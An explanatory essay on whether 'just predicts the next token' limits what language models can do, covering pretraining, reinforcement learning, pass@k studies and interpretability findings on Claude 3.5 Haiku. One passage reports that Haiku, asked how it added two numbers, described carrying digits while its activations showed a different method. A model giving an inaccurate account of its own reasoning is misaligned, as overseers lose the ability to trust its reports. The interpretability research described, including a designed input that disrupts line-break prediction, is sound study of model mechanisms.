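# What next-token prediction does and does not show about a language model's abilities

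## What is the "just predicts the next token" argument?

A large language model is a computer program that takes the start of a sentence and calculates a probability for everything that might come next. Other software picks one continuation, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building up a paragraph piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Many linguists, computer scientists and journalists argue that a system that just predicts the next word cannot plan what it writes, model the world its words describe, or have goals.

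The argument matters practically as well as philosophically. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that if everyone accepted it, it would be hard to see how these systems could pose an existential threat, or why anyone should think them more than a clever gimmick. Whether the argument works depends on details of how language models learn and run.

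### How a language model learns and writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the examples "apple", "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary, the complete list of tokens, before training starts. A small deterministic program called a tokenizer then translates between text and tokens.

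Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. *Large Language Models* (2026) makes explicit that these probabilities depend on the whole preceding sequence, up to some maximum length, not just the last word or two. After "Twinkle twinkle", a good model puts most of the probability on "little" and spreads the small remainder over all other tokens, including unlikely ones such as "banana".

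A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, computes the probabilities. It takes in each token as a list of numbers, combines these lists with its weights through a series of layers, and produces a score for each vocabulary entry. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

Training uses text that people have written. The network processes the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the network incurs a very large loss if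 it gives almost no probability to the token that comes next.

The words "next token" make the training target sound smaller than it is, because lowering the loss on each next token is the same as raising the probability of entire texts. Suppose a phrase has three tokens and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, which add up to 3.10. The product of the three probabilities is 0.045, which is the probability the network gave to the whole phrase, and −log 0.045 is also 3.10.

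After each comparison, the training program adjusts the model's weights. It uses calculus to find, for every weight, the direction in which a slight change would reduce the loss, and nudges all the weights that way. It then repeats the process on more text, for trillions of tokens in the case of large models. Training doesn't keep a list of which word followed which. It changes weights, and the finished network performs whatever computation those changes produced. A popular essay, *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026), instead describes a model that writes down its wrong guesses in a "statistical word ledger" and looks things up there later. The essay admits to oversimplifying, but this mistake matters a great deal for the argument.

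During training, the network always predicts from the correct preceding text, which researchers call teacher forcing. In use, there is no correct text to supply, so software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Murray Shanahan, 2024) describes a chatbot as one loop inside another. The inner loop samples a reply token by token, and the outer loop alternates between the user's turns and the system's. Shanahan reserves the phrase "bare-bones" for the model without the loops, which is a function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities and does nothing until someone builds a system around it.

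A model trained only to predict the next token, known as a base model, behaves very differently from a chatbot. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper gave GPT-2, a small and old base model, the words "who was the president in 1880". Instead of naming anyone, it continued the sentence with an invented remark about "the first president ever to resign under fire". In ordinary prose, that fragment is more likely to be followed by more about the person than by an answer. Chatbots answer because developers train them further, on other objectives.

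### Looking inside a network

A network computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, as it turns input tokens into probabilities for the next token. The activations depend on the text, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. If a model keeps track of who is in which room as it processes a detective story, the tracking would show up in its activations.

Researchers look for such things with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one piece of information from the activations. Suppose the text is a record of chess moves and the researchers want to predict whether a certain square is occupied. They run many games through the model, save the activations, and label each set with the true state of the square. They then train the probe on most of the sets and test it on the rest. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain that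 information.

It does not follow that the model uses it. Activations that distinguish one word from another also carry, by implication, the word's length and the number of its vowels, and a probe could learn to extract either, though nothing later in the network might depend on them. A powerful probe can also do the work itself: from activations that merely record the moves played, it could reconstruct the board on its own. So researchers also perform interventions. They change the activations in the middle of a run, so that the probe would now report the square as empty, and check whether the model's predictions become those that suit the altered board. The particular change matters, since a big enough disturbance will spoil any output. (Nor does a failed probe prove much. The information may be present in a form that the probe could not pick up.)

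### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument runs something like this:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
2. The model outputs one token at a time.
3. The model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token.
4. A system like that does nothing except work out which words tend to follow which.
5. Therefore it cannot plan, cannot model the world and cannot have goals.

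People who make the argument seldom state the fourth step, though the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. The first three steps describe how engineers built the model and how it runs. The fourth is about the mechanism, the computation that the trained network performs, which the earlier steps don't describe.

The first three premises are also easy to confuse, although any of them could be true without the others. The training premise describes the model's history. Developers who trained a model to predict could go on to train it for something else, and it would still produce its output one token at a time. The premise about output describes only its form, and would hold however the model was trained. It more or less holds for people too. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with the linguist Emily Bender, one of the interviewers recalls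 explaining the next-word account to a philosophy professor, who joked that this was roughly how he did it too. The fixed amount of computation comes from the architecture. The network has a set number of layers, so for a text of a given length it does the same amount of arithmetic whether the next token completes a nursery rhyme or names the winning move in a chess problem.

Conflating these leads to arguments between people who may not disagree about much. Piper writes that ChatGPT and its rivals are not simply next-token predictors. A reader replies below the article that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage of its production, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. Both can be right, because Piper is talking mainly about what developers trained the systems to do, and the reader is talking about what they output.

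The argument is used to support three separate conclusions: that language models do not plan, have no world model, and have no goals. Planning here means holding a later word or idea in the activations before writing it, and choosing the earlier words to suit, as a comedian settles on a punchline before writing the set-up. People who deny that models plan rely on the second and third premises. They argue that nothing later in the text exists yet, that small errors could compound over a long passage, and that the model gets no extra time for a hard choice. A world model is an internal representation of the state of what the text describes, which the network uses to work out what comes next. The argument against world models is that the network has only ever had words to learn from. The argument against goals is that training rewarded accuracy about text, which is not a preference for how anything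 should turn out.

Evidence that a language model has one of these abilities does not settle whether it has the others. A program could track every piece on a chessboard without looking ahead, and a thermostat steers a house towards a temperature without representing the house. The critics also claim that models "cannot" do these things, which is stronger than saying they "do not". The weaker claim would describe only current models and need occasional revision, while one clear counterexample is enough to refute the stronger one.

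Grzankowski and colleagues object to the word "just". At bottom a language model does linear algebra, but nobody calls it just a number cruncher, because that would leave out something true and useful. They think "just a next-token predictor" leaves things out in the same way. Suppose one system is good on baseball history and another on baking. Both predict tokens, so that description doesn't explain why the first can list the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. This argument falls well short of showing that models plan or have goals. It does show that a true description of a system at one level need not be the whole truth about it, so the claim that a model "just" predicts tokens needs a separate argument.

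Some critics argue instead that language models lack senses and a body, or that they lack consciousness. Those are different arguments, and they would be just as strong or weak if the models had learned by some means other than predicting tokens.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known slogan comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". Bender recalls that when they were writing it in late 2020, language models served mostly as parts of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for instance, a model would rank candidate sentences by how plausible they looked. The paper was partly a warning about what would happen if people began to use the models to generate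 text.

The 2021 paper's central claim is about meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues are right to separate it from the claim about prediction, since a mechanism that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to what they mean, and a parrot mimics sounds without predicting any. The paper makes one claim about ability, that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This is hard to test as a forecast because nobody has an independent list of such tasks, so whenever a model succeeds at something new, a defender can say that it was one of them.

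Bender's more recent statements, from the October 2024 interview, are closer to the next-token argument. She objects to saying that a model sometimes makes mistakes, because "it's always just working with 'what's a likely next word'", and if the output happens to be true, "that's by chance". The first claim is a fair account of pretraining, but the second is overstated. Where the training text is mostly accurate, the likely continuation of "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is also the true one, and the accuracy of the text explains why. Bender answers the professor's joke by saying that people always take in form and meaning together, while a language model gets "form only", because its training data are sequences of letters. She said something similar in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, where she granted that people reuse one another's phrases, but said they do so because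 the phrases mean something to them and they intend to communicate. These replies rest on what was in the training data and what counts as communication, and no longer on words coming out one at a time.

Press versions of the argument have fewer qualifications. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models produce writing by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", and that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. Piper quotes both passages to attack them. One of Piper's replies is that a chatbot will, on request, write grammatical text that is deliberately surprising, which is odd behaviour for a device that can only produce the likeliest word. But surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for surprising text. Piper's better reply is an example of what the systems do. While Piper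 was writing the article, Claude was modifying a video game in another window, and when the game crashed it found the screenshot of the error message, diagnosed the fault and repaired it. Anyone who claims that language models cannot understand has to either identify which part of this a next-token predictor could not do or explain how a next-token predictor did it.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes the most detailed case against language models' ability to plan. He calls them "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is an old, simple method that predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, classically by counting how often each sequence occurs in a body of text. Kambhampati estimates that the model behind the original ChatGPT was roughly a 3001-gram model. This accurately describes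 the model's input and output, but it cannot be literally true of the mechanism. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power of 14,097 possible sequences of 3,000 tokens, and almost none of them has ever occurred. A table of counts would have no data for a new sequence, so the network must be doing something other than looking up the answer.

Kambhampati's name for the something is "approximate retrieval": the model rebuilds a plausible completion from patterns in its training text, without a guarantee that it is correct. Nothing in the training or use of these models, he writes, suggests that they can do principled reasoning, which often involves computationally hard search. Here the premise about fixed computation lends support, since some searches take vastly more steps than others and the network gives every token the same pass through the same layers. (Whether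 a model can get round this by writing out intermediate steps is another matter.)

Kambhampati's group also gave models problems from automated planning competitions, among them Blocks World, where the task is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks into a required pattern. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the Blocks World problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which leaves the logic of a problem unchanged, GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning software still solved the problems easily. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was relying on familiar wording. But it applies to particular models from 2022 and 2023, and researchers had to test those models to get it, because nobody could have inferred it from the training objective. Kambhampati also uses "planning" in a different sense, to mean producing a sequence of actions that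 would work if someone carried it out. A model could fail at that and still choose the start of a sentence to fit a planned ending.

The most prominent critic on world models is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner whose company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his definition of a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A system with such a model can plan by comparing the results of different actions. This definition requires more than representing the state of what a text describes, because the system must also predict how that state would change under actions nobody has taken. LeCun told the audience in April 2026 that "almost none of those systems at the moment" can predict the outcomes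 of their actions. That is much milder than saying they cannot, though elsewhere in the lecture he treated language models as a dead end. His reasons, as Brown reports them, concern learning from text rather than from video and other sensory data, and do not involve token-by-token prediction.

Shanahan (2022) gives the most careful version of the argument in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He writes that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are likely to come next in the body of human writing, rather than asking about the Moon. On his account, a bare-bones model strictly speaking has no knowledge, because at bottom it only performs "sequence prediction". Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

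Shanahan also considers the objection that training for accurate prediction may have produced internal mechanisms that deserve words like "knowledge" and "belief". He replies that belief in the full sense requires access to something outside the text against which a model could check its words, and that the mechanisms, "whatever they are", give a bare model no such access. He does not reply that a simple objective can only yield a simple mechanism, and he says he is not arguing that a system built on a language model could never merit talk of beliefs and intentions.

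Readers still took him for a reductionist, and in 2024 he published the clarification that separates the bare model from the loops around it. He explains that he did not intend words like "just" and "really" in the earlier paper as metaphysical claims, and that he should have written that many tasks requiring intelligence can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. He also argues that the word "belief" requires less caution as developers add cameras, web access, the ability to run code, and eventually bodies. His thesis is about when a word fits, and it leaves open what computation a trained network performs.

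## Are today's models trained only to predict?

The argument's first premise, that developers trained the model to predict the next token, now describes only pretraining, the long first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, and all of this later training is called post-training.

Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument illustrates the difference. Piper repeated the question about the president in 1880 to the GPT-2 base model and added "answer in iambic pentameter". GPT-2 continued the prompt as a story about a Mrs. Taylor, her sons and an old letter. Claude, a current assistant, wrote a poem. The poem was not good, and Claude criticised its metre and clichés when asked to, but it was clearly an attempt at the task.

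GPT-2's small size might explain the failure, though. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made a fairer comparison, between OpenAI models with the same architecture. Human raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### From given text to scored output

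Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. *OpenRLHF* (2024) gives the loss for this stage:

−Σ log p(token | instruction and earlier tokens)

Instruction tuning minimises the same sum of −log p as pretraining, but on different text. A model with no training beyond this has still learned only by predicting, although it now predicts the sort of answer a contractor would write.

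Reinforcement learning changes the training objective. In the version based on human preferences, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Researchers train a second network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people ranked higher. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

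For mathematics and code, a simple program can score a solution by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running tests. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying this method directly to a base model, without instruction tuning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution's weight in training was its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the score counted only correctness and 4 of the 16 solutions were right, each right one would get a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This training gave the model no example solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its solutions grew much longer as it checked its work and tried alternatives.

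Reinforcement learning on language models typically maximises something like this:

average score of the model's own outputs − β × drift from the starting model

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the current model and its probability under the starting model, averaged over many outputs that the current model wrote. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers want a penalty. Without one, the best possible model would write only the highest-scoring text.

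The reinforcement learning formula contains no correct next token. Pretraining and instruction tuning both fit the model to a fixed body of outside text, as *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) points out, while reinforcement learning uses text that the model generates. It makes a word more likely if the word tends to appear in solutions that reach the right answer, even if it would be a poor guess about human writing. Scoring whole outputs might also encourage planning or give a model goals, but the formula alone does not show that it does either.

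### The case that it is still a predictor

The reader who objected to Piper's article commented that models still output next-token probabilities and that "almost all the information in the LLM is embedded in the base model".

Training budgets give some support to the claim that language models are trained only to predict. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call the claim "often factually incorrect" but grant that the vast majority of data and computing power goes into pretraining. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU hours and post-training took 5,000, or less than 0.2% of the total. That excludes the reinforcement learning DeepSeek ran on the same base model to make R1. Pretraining still took most of the GPU hours for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model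 whose post-training took about nine days.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, however, describes a shift from scaling up pretraining, which grew a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, to using large amounts of reinforcement learning. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training. Cursor, which makes coding software, puts 85% of the compute for its Composer 2.5 model into "additional training and RL" on top of another company's open model, but that figure doesn't separate reinforcement learning from further next-token training. A stage's share of compute is also a poor measure of its effect. In Ouyang's study, further training with a few tens of thousands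 of prompts improved raters' opinion of the output more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

The mathematical version of the reply is better. Korbak and colleagues show that the penalised objective has an exact optimum:

new probability of a text = starting probability × exp(score/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the model and this reweighted distribution. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when the model matches the reweighted distribution.

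Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the weight of each right answer by exp(4), or about 54.6, and the weight of each wrong answer by exp(0), or 1. The right answers then have a total weight of 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46, and the wrong ones have 0.9. Dividing 5.46 by the combined weight of 6.36 shows that the model now answers correctly about 86% of the time. Training has only changed how likely the model's existing answers are. If it was twice as likely to give one correct solution as another, it still is. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the score as the evidence, and they think it is a mistake to think of the process as reinforcement learning.

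This result is correct, but it limits what post-training can do much less than it seems to. An answer with a starting probability of one in a million would rise only to about one in 18,000 with β at 0.25, but to 99.8% with β at 0.05. Language models give some probability to every possible text, so "a reweighted base model" could describe a system that does almost anything.

DeepSeek used a penalty coefficient of only 0.001. It also replaced the starting model in the penalty with the latest version every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. After each replacement, the reweighting starts again from the updated model, so a second round of the worked example would raise 86% to 99.7%. The result would still formally be the base model reweighted, but the penalty would barely limit how far the model could move from the base model.

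The formula also describes an optimum, and training may stop well short of it. During reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the outputs it produces, so a correct answer it never produces can't be scored. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond its base.

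### How much does reinforcement learning add?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that its base model cannot solve even with many attempts. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

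The trained models did much better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained counterpart did. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base models also already gave a high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change this.

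In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, its chance of at least one success in 256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise that chance, but it makes the model's outputs less varied, so it loses rare solutions to other problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. Even ordinary training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost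 the ability to solve a larger number of others.

Under DeepSeek's formula, a model can't learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every score in the group is zero, every score equals the average, so all the weights are zero. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a score of −1 and kept that score as the weight, so training could at least make the failed approaches less likely. Cai and colleagues instead ran three rounds in which they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

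Research on activations is divided too. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in a small model's solutions and trained probes to detect them at 13 points during reinforcement learning. The probes did about equally well throughout, which suggests that the model's internal representation of an error did not improve. But the model's accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. Its pass@256 also rose, by what works out to three problems out of 128. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly amplified activation patterns the base model already had, but it also found 13 patterns with no detectable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. Model size may matter as well. *LUMOS* (2026) interprets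 its results as evidence of new reasoning ability at 7 billion weights and mostly more efficient sampling at 32 billion.

On this evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning on small and medium-sized models mainly makes them reliable at what they could already do occasionally. Reinforcement learning can add more when developers aim it at problems the model fails. Part of the dispute is about what to call "new". A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries will fail 256 attempts in a row about 60% of the time, so a score of zero does not show that the ability was missing. But a base model is not much use on a problem if it needs hundreds of attempts and someone to pick out the right one.

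Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written out by a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. Distillation uses next-token loss, and so does the teacher step that Cai and colleagues added. In these experiments, the clearest gains in what models could solve came when training included next-token prediction on better text.

### What remains true

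Developers don't train today's assistants only to predict. These systems still output a probability for each possible next token, and pretraining is still the foundation and, for many models, the largest part of the work. But the word "predicts" fits their output less well than it fits a base model's. A base model's probabilities estimate how an existing text continues. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities determine what the model will write, and there may be no existing text to check them against.

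Correcting the premise doesn't refute the argument, because a critic can restate it about base models, for which the premise is exactly true. The critic might add, citing Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. But that would weaken the argument, because if the reasoning in today's assistants was already present in their base models, then next-token prediction produced it.

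## Does a simple objective produce a simple mechanism?

The loss depends only on the probabilities that a network outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. Suppose the training text contains every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. One network could store all 10,000 answers. Another could add the last digits, carry the one and add the tens. If both gave every right answer a probability of 1, both would have a loss of zero. They would differ only on sums outside the training text, such as 136 + 259, for which the first network has no stored answer.

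The argument's fourth step is that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except work out which words tend to follow which. The main logical problem with this step is that an objective determines which outputs training rewards, but not how the network produces them. For the same reason, good predictions don't show that a network has learned the laws behind what it predicts. Networks have learned to predict planetary orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity.

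The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction in the early 1980s. He argued that a full account of an information-processing system has to cover what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and what physical machinery carries them out. For example, a cash register could add in decimal or binary, with gears or chips, and knowing that it adds doesn't tell us which. "Predicts the next token" describes what a language model computes, though incompletely, because training only checks the model's outputs on the training text. Whether the model plans or has a world model is a question about its representations and steps.

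### What is wrong with "just"

Hussain and colleagues borrow the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Justaism" for claims that language models are "just" something simple. People who make these claims often don't specify which capacity the models lack, or why a simple description would rule it out. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call the mistake of inferring that a system lacks a capacity from a simple description of it the redescription fallacy. A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, and brain activity as neurons firing, but these descriptions don't show that pianos can't produce harmony or that brains can't think.

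Some arguments of this form are valid. Millière and Buckner accept them if they come with evidence that the kind of system described inherently lacks the ability in question. For example, a model with access to only the previous two words can't reliably make a verb agree with a subject ten words back. But "next-token predictor" is too broad a description to rule out much, since it covers that model, a modern chatbot and a person filling in the blanks in a newspaper quiz.

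Grzankowski and colleagues make a different objection, about function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers redesigned it for children. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but Grzankowski and colleagues think it is still just a water displacer, because it was designed as one and its makers don't seem to have reformulated it for the new use. They think language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. This is a reasonable view about what to call the systems, but it doesn't cover base models, which haven't had this further training. A product can also acquire a new function without much change to how it works.

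The best reply to the fourth step is to look at what trained networks compute.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completes "36+59=". They first broke its activations into features, recurring patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features strengthen or weaken which others.

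The network computes 36 + 59 through two pathways at once. In one, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a total near 92. In the other, which handles only last digits, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for "the total ends in 5". Together, the pathways produce the answer 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

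When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the one and added the tens. People explain addition this way in the model's training text, but the researchers found a different method in its activations.

The same last-digit feature is active in text with no plus sign. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model must predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to add.

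Critics who say language models retrieve things from memory are partly right here, because the last-digit step is a memorised table. But the table needs only 100 pairs of digits, and the network combines it with a separate estimate and uses it in contexts as different as arithmetic and bibliography. "Working out which words tend to follow which" describes this poorly. However, Haiku has had post-training, so its arithmetic might not come from prediction alone.

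### How Claude knows when a line is full

Computer code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. The line break is a token, so a model trained on such documents has to predict when one comes next. This is difficult because the network receives each token as an identifying number that doesn't indicate how many characters the token has. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

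One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and ends with the 42-character line "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

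The mechanism has four main steps:

1. **Counting the characters so far.** Several attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, estimate the count. Each works roughly from the number of tokens since the last line break, multiplied by an average length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Added together, their outputs give a good estimate.
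2. **Measuring the line width.** At each line break, the network represents how long the line before it was.
3. **Comparing the two.** Other attention heads respond most strongly when the count is slightly below the width. One of these heads on its own could not tell 5 remaining characters from 17, so the network combines several that respond at different distances from the edge.
4. **Checking the next word.** The network combines the space left with the length of the word it expects to write. If the word is too long, the probability of a line break goes up.

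The network represents counts from 1 to 150 with activations that follow a twisting curve through six dimensions, rather than as a single number that rises along a line. This helps the attention heads compare the count with the width, because they can rotate the curve for the count until it lines up with the curve for the width, at a small offset. It also keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without needing enormous values for the large ones.

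Gurnee and colleagues tested this account with interventions. When they deleted the six-dimensional part of the activations, predictions got much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. When they replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, the model's line-break prediction changed to suit the substituted count.

They also used the mechanism to design an illusion, which shows that they at least partly understood it. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew some of the counting heads' attention away from the previous line break and badly disrupted the model's prediction of a new one, which was originally at 79%. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive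 were mainly symbols from code.

Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model estimates the line width from several earlier lines, or how it handles cases where several next words of different lengths are plausible. The exact geometry may matter less than their account suggests. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), deleting an idealised version of the curve had little effect at ordinary line widths, though errors grew at larger ones.

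The case is still a problem for the fourth step, because the task here is only next-token prediction. Post-training is an unlikely explanation, since even tiny models without it can learn to predict line breaks. Yet the objective includes nothing about characters, widths or subtraction. It also doesn't guarantee that every model will learn the skill equally well. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a comparison of open models, found that size alone does not determine how good they are at it.

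The model also keeps its count throughout the line, although the count matters mostly near the end. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) suggests how training can produce features that don't help predict the immediate next token. The network can use activations from earlier tokens when predicting later ones, so training can reward it for computing something now that lowers the loss on later tokens. The network also applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position may also run at others where it isn't. The name "next-token prediction" is therefore misleading about what training can reward.

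### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

A weaker version of the fourth step accepts that the mechanism may be complicated, but holds that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that the objective sets no such limit.

One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The author of the list can easily write an entry by choosing 89 and 97, multiplying them, and writing "8,633, 89, 97". A model that predicts the entry is given 8,633 first and has to find its factors. Suppose the smaller prime always comes first and each prime is one token. The smaller prime must be below 93, the approximate square root of 8,633, which leaves 24 candidates. A model that spreads its probability evenly over them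 has a loss of log 24, or about 3.18, on that token. A model that can factor the number has a loss of zero. Training would therefore reward a model for learning to factor numbers, which the author of the list never had to do.

The same thing can happen in ordinary prose. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay, describes a hypothetical case in which doctors write notes about a disease that none of them understands. They record a cough, then a fever. A model would be better at predicting "fever" if it had worked out how the disease develops. The essay concludes that a network trained to predict accurately enough will end up with a theory of the disease, but this doesn't follow, because the network might do well enough by learning that coughs and fevers often appear together.

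Yudkowsky's argument is only about what training rewards, and he doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers. A model that could foresee the stock market would have a lower loss on newspapers, because they print share prices, but that is no reason to think any model will learn to do so. He goes too far when he calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. As one reviewer of the essay replied, the task of being a human isn't limited to human ability either. People could always be better at predicting what they will see or getting what they want. Any task looks harder than another if you compare perfect performance at the first with ordinary performance at the second.

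Stefano Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, takes nearly the opposite view. He agrees that prediction can teach skills indirectly. To predict what a character in a story will say, for instance, it helps to keep track of what the character wants and knows. But he thinks that the range of skills a model can learn this way is probably limited to those of the human writers, because people shaped language to suit their own minds, so human abilities should be enough to understand it. (He allows that a model might exercise those skills better than people do.)

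Nolfi's reason is plausible for understanding what a writer meant, but less convincing for text that records events the writer didn't understand, such as the case notes. He also says that training is less likely to produce a skill the more indirectly that skill is connected to the prediction task, which is a reason not to expect too much from Yudkowsky's examples. The objective doesn't limit models to human ability, but how capable a particular model becomes depends on its architecture, its data and how long it trains.

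### What evolution and the brain can show

Critics of the argument that language models are "just" next-token predictors often compare the models with living things. Hussain and colleagues joke that by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", since natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants. Yet natural selection produced people who write symphonies and take vows of celibacy.

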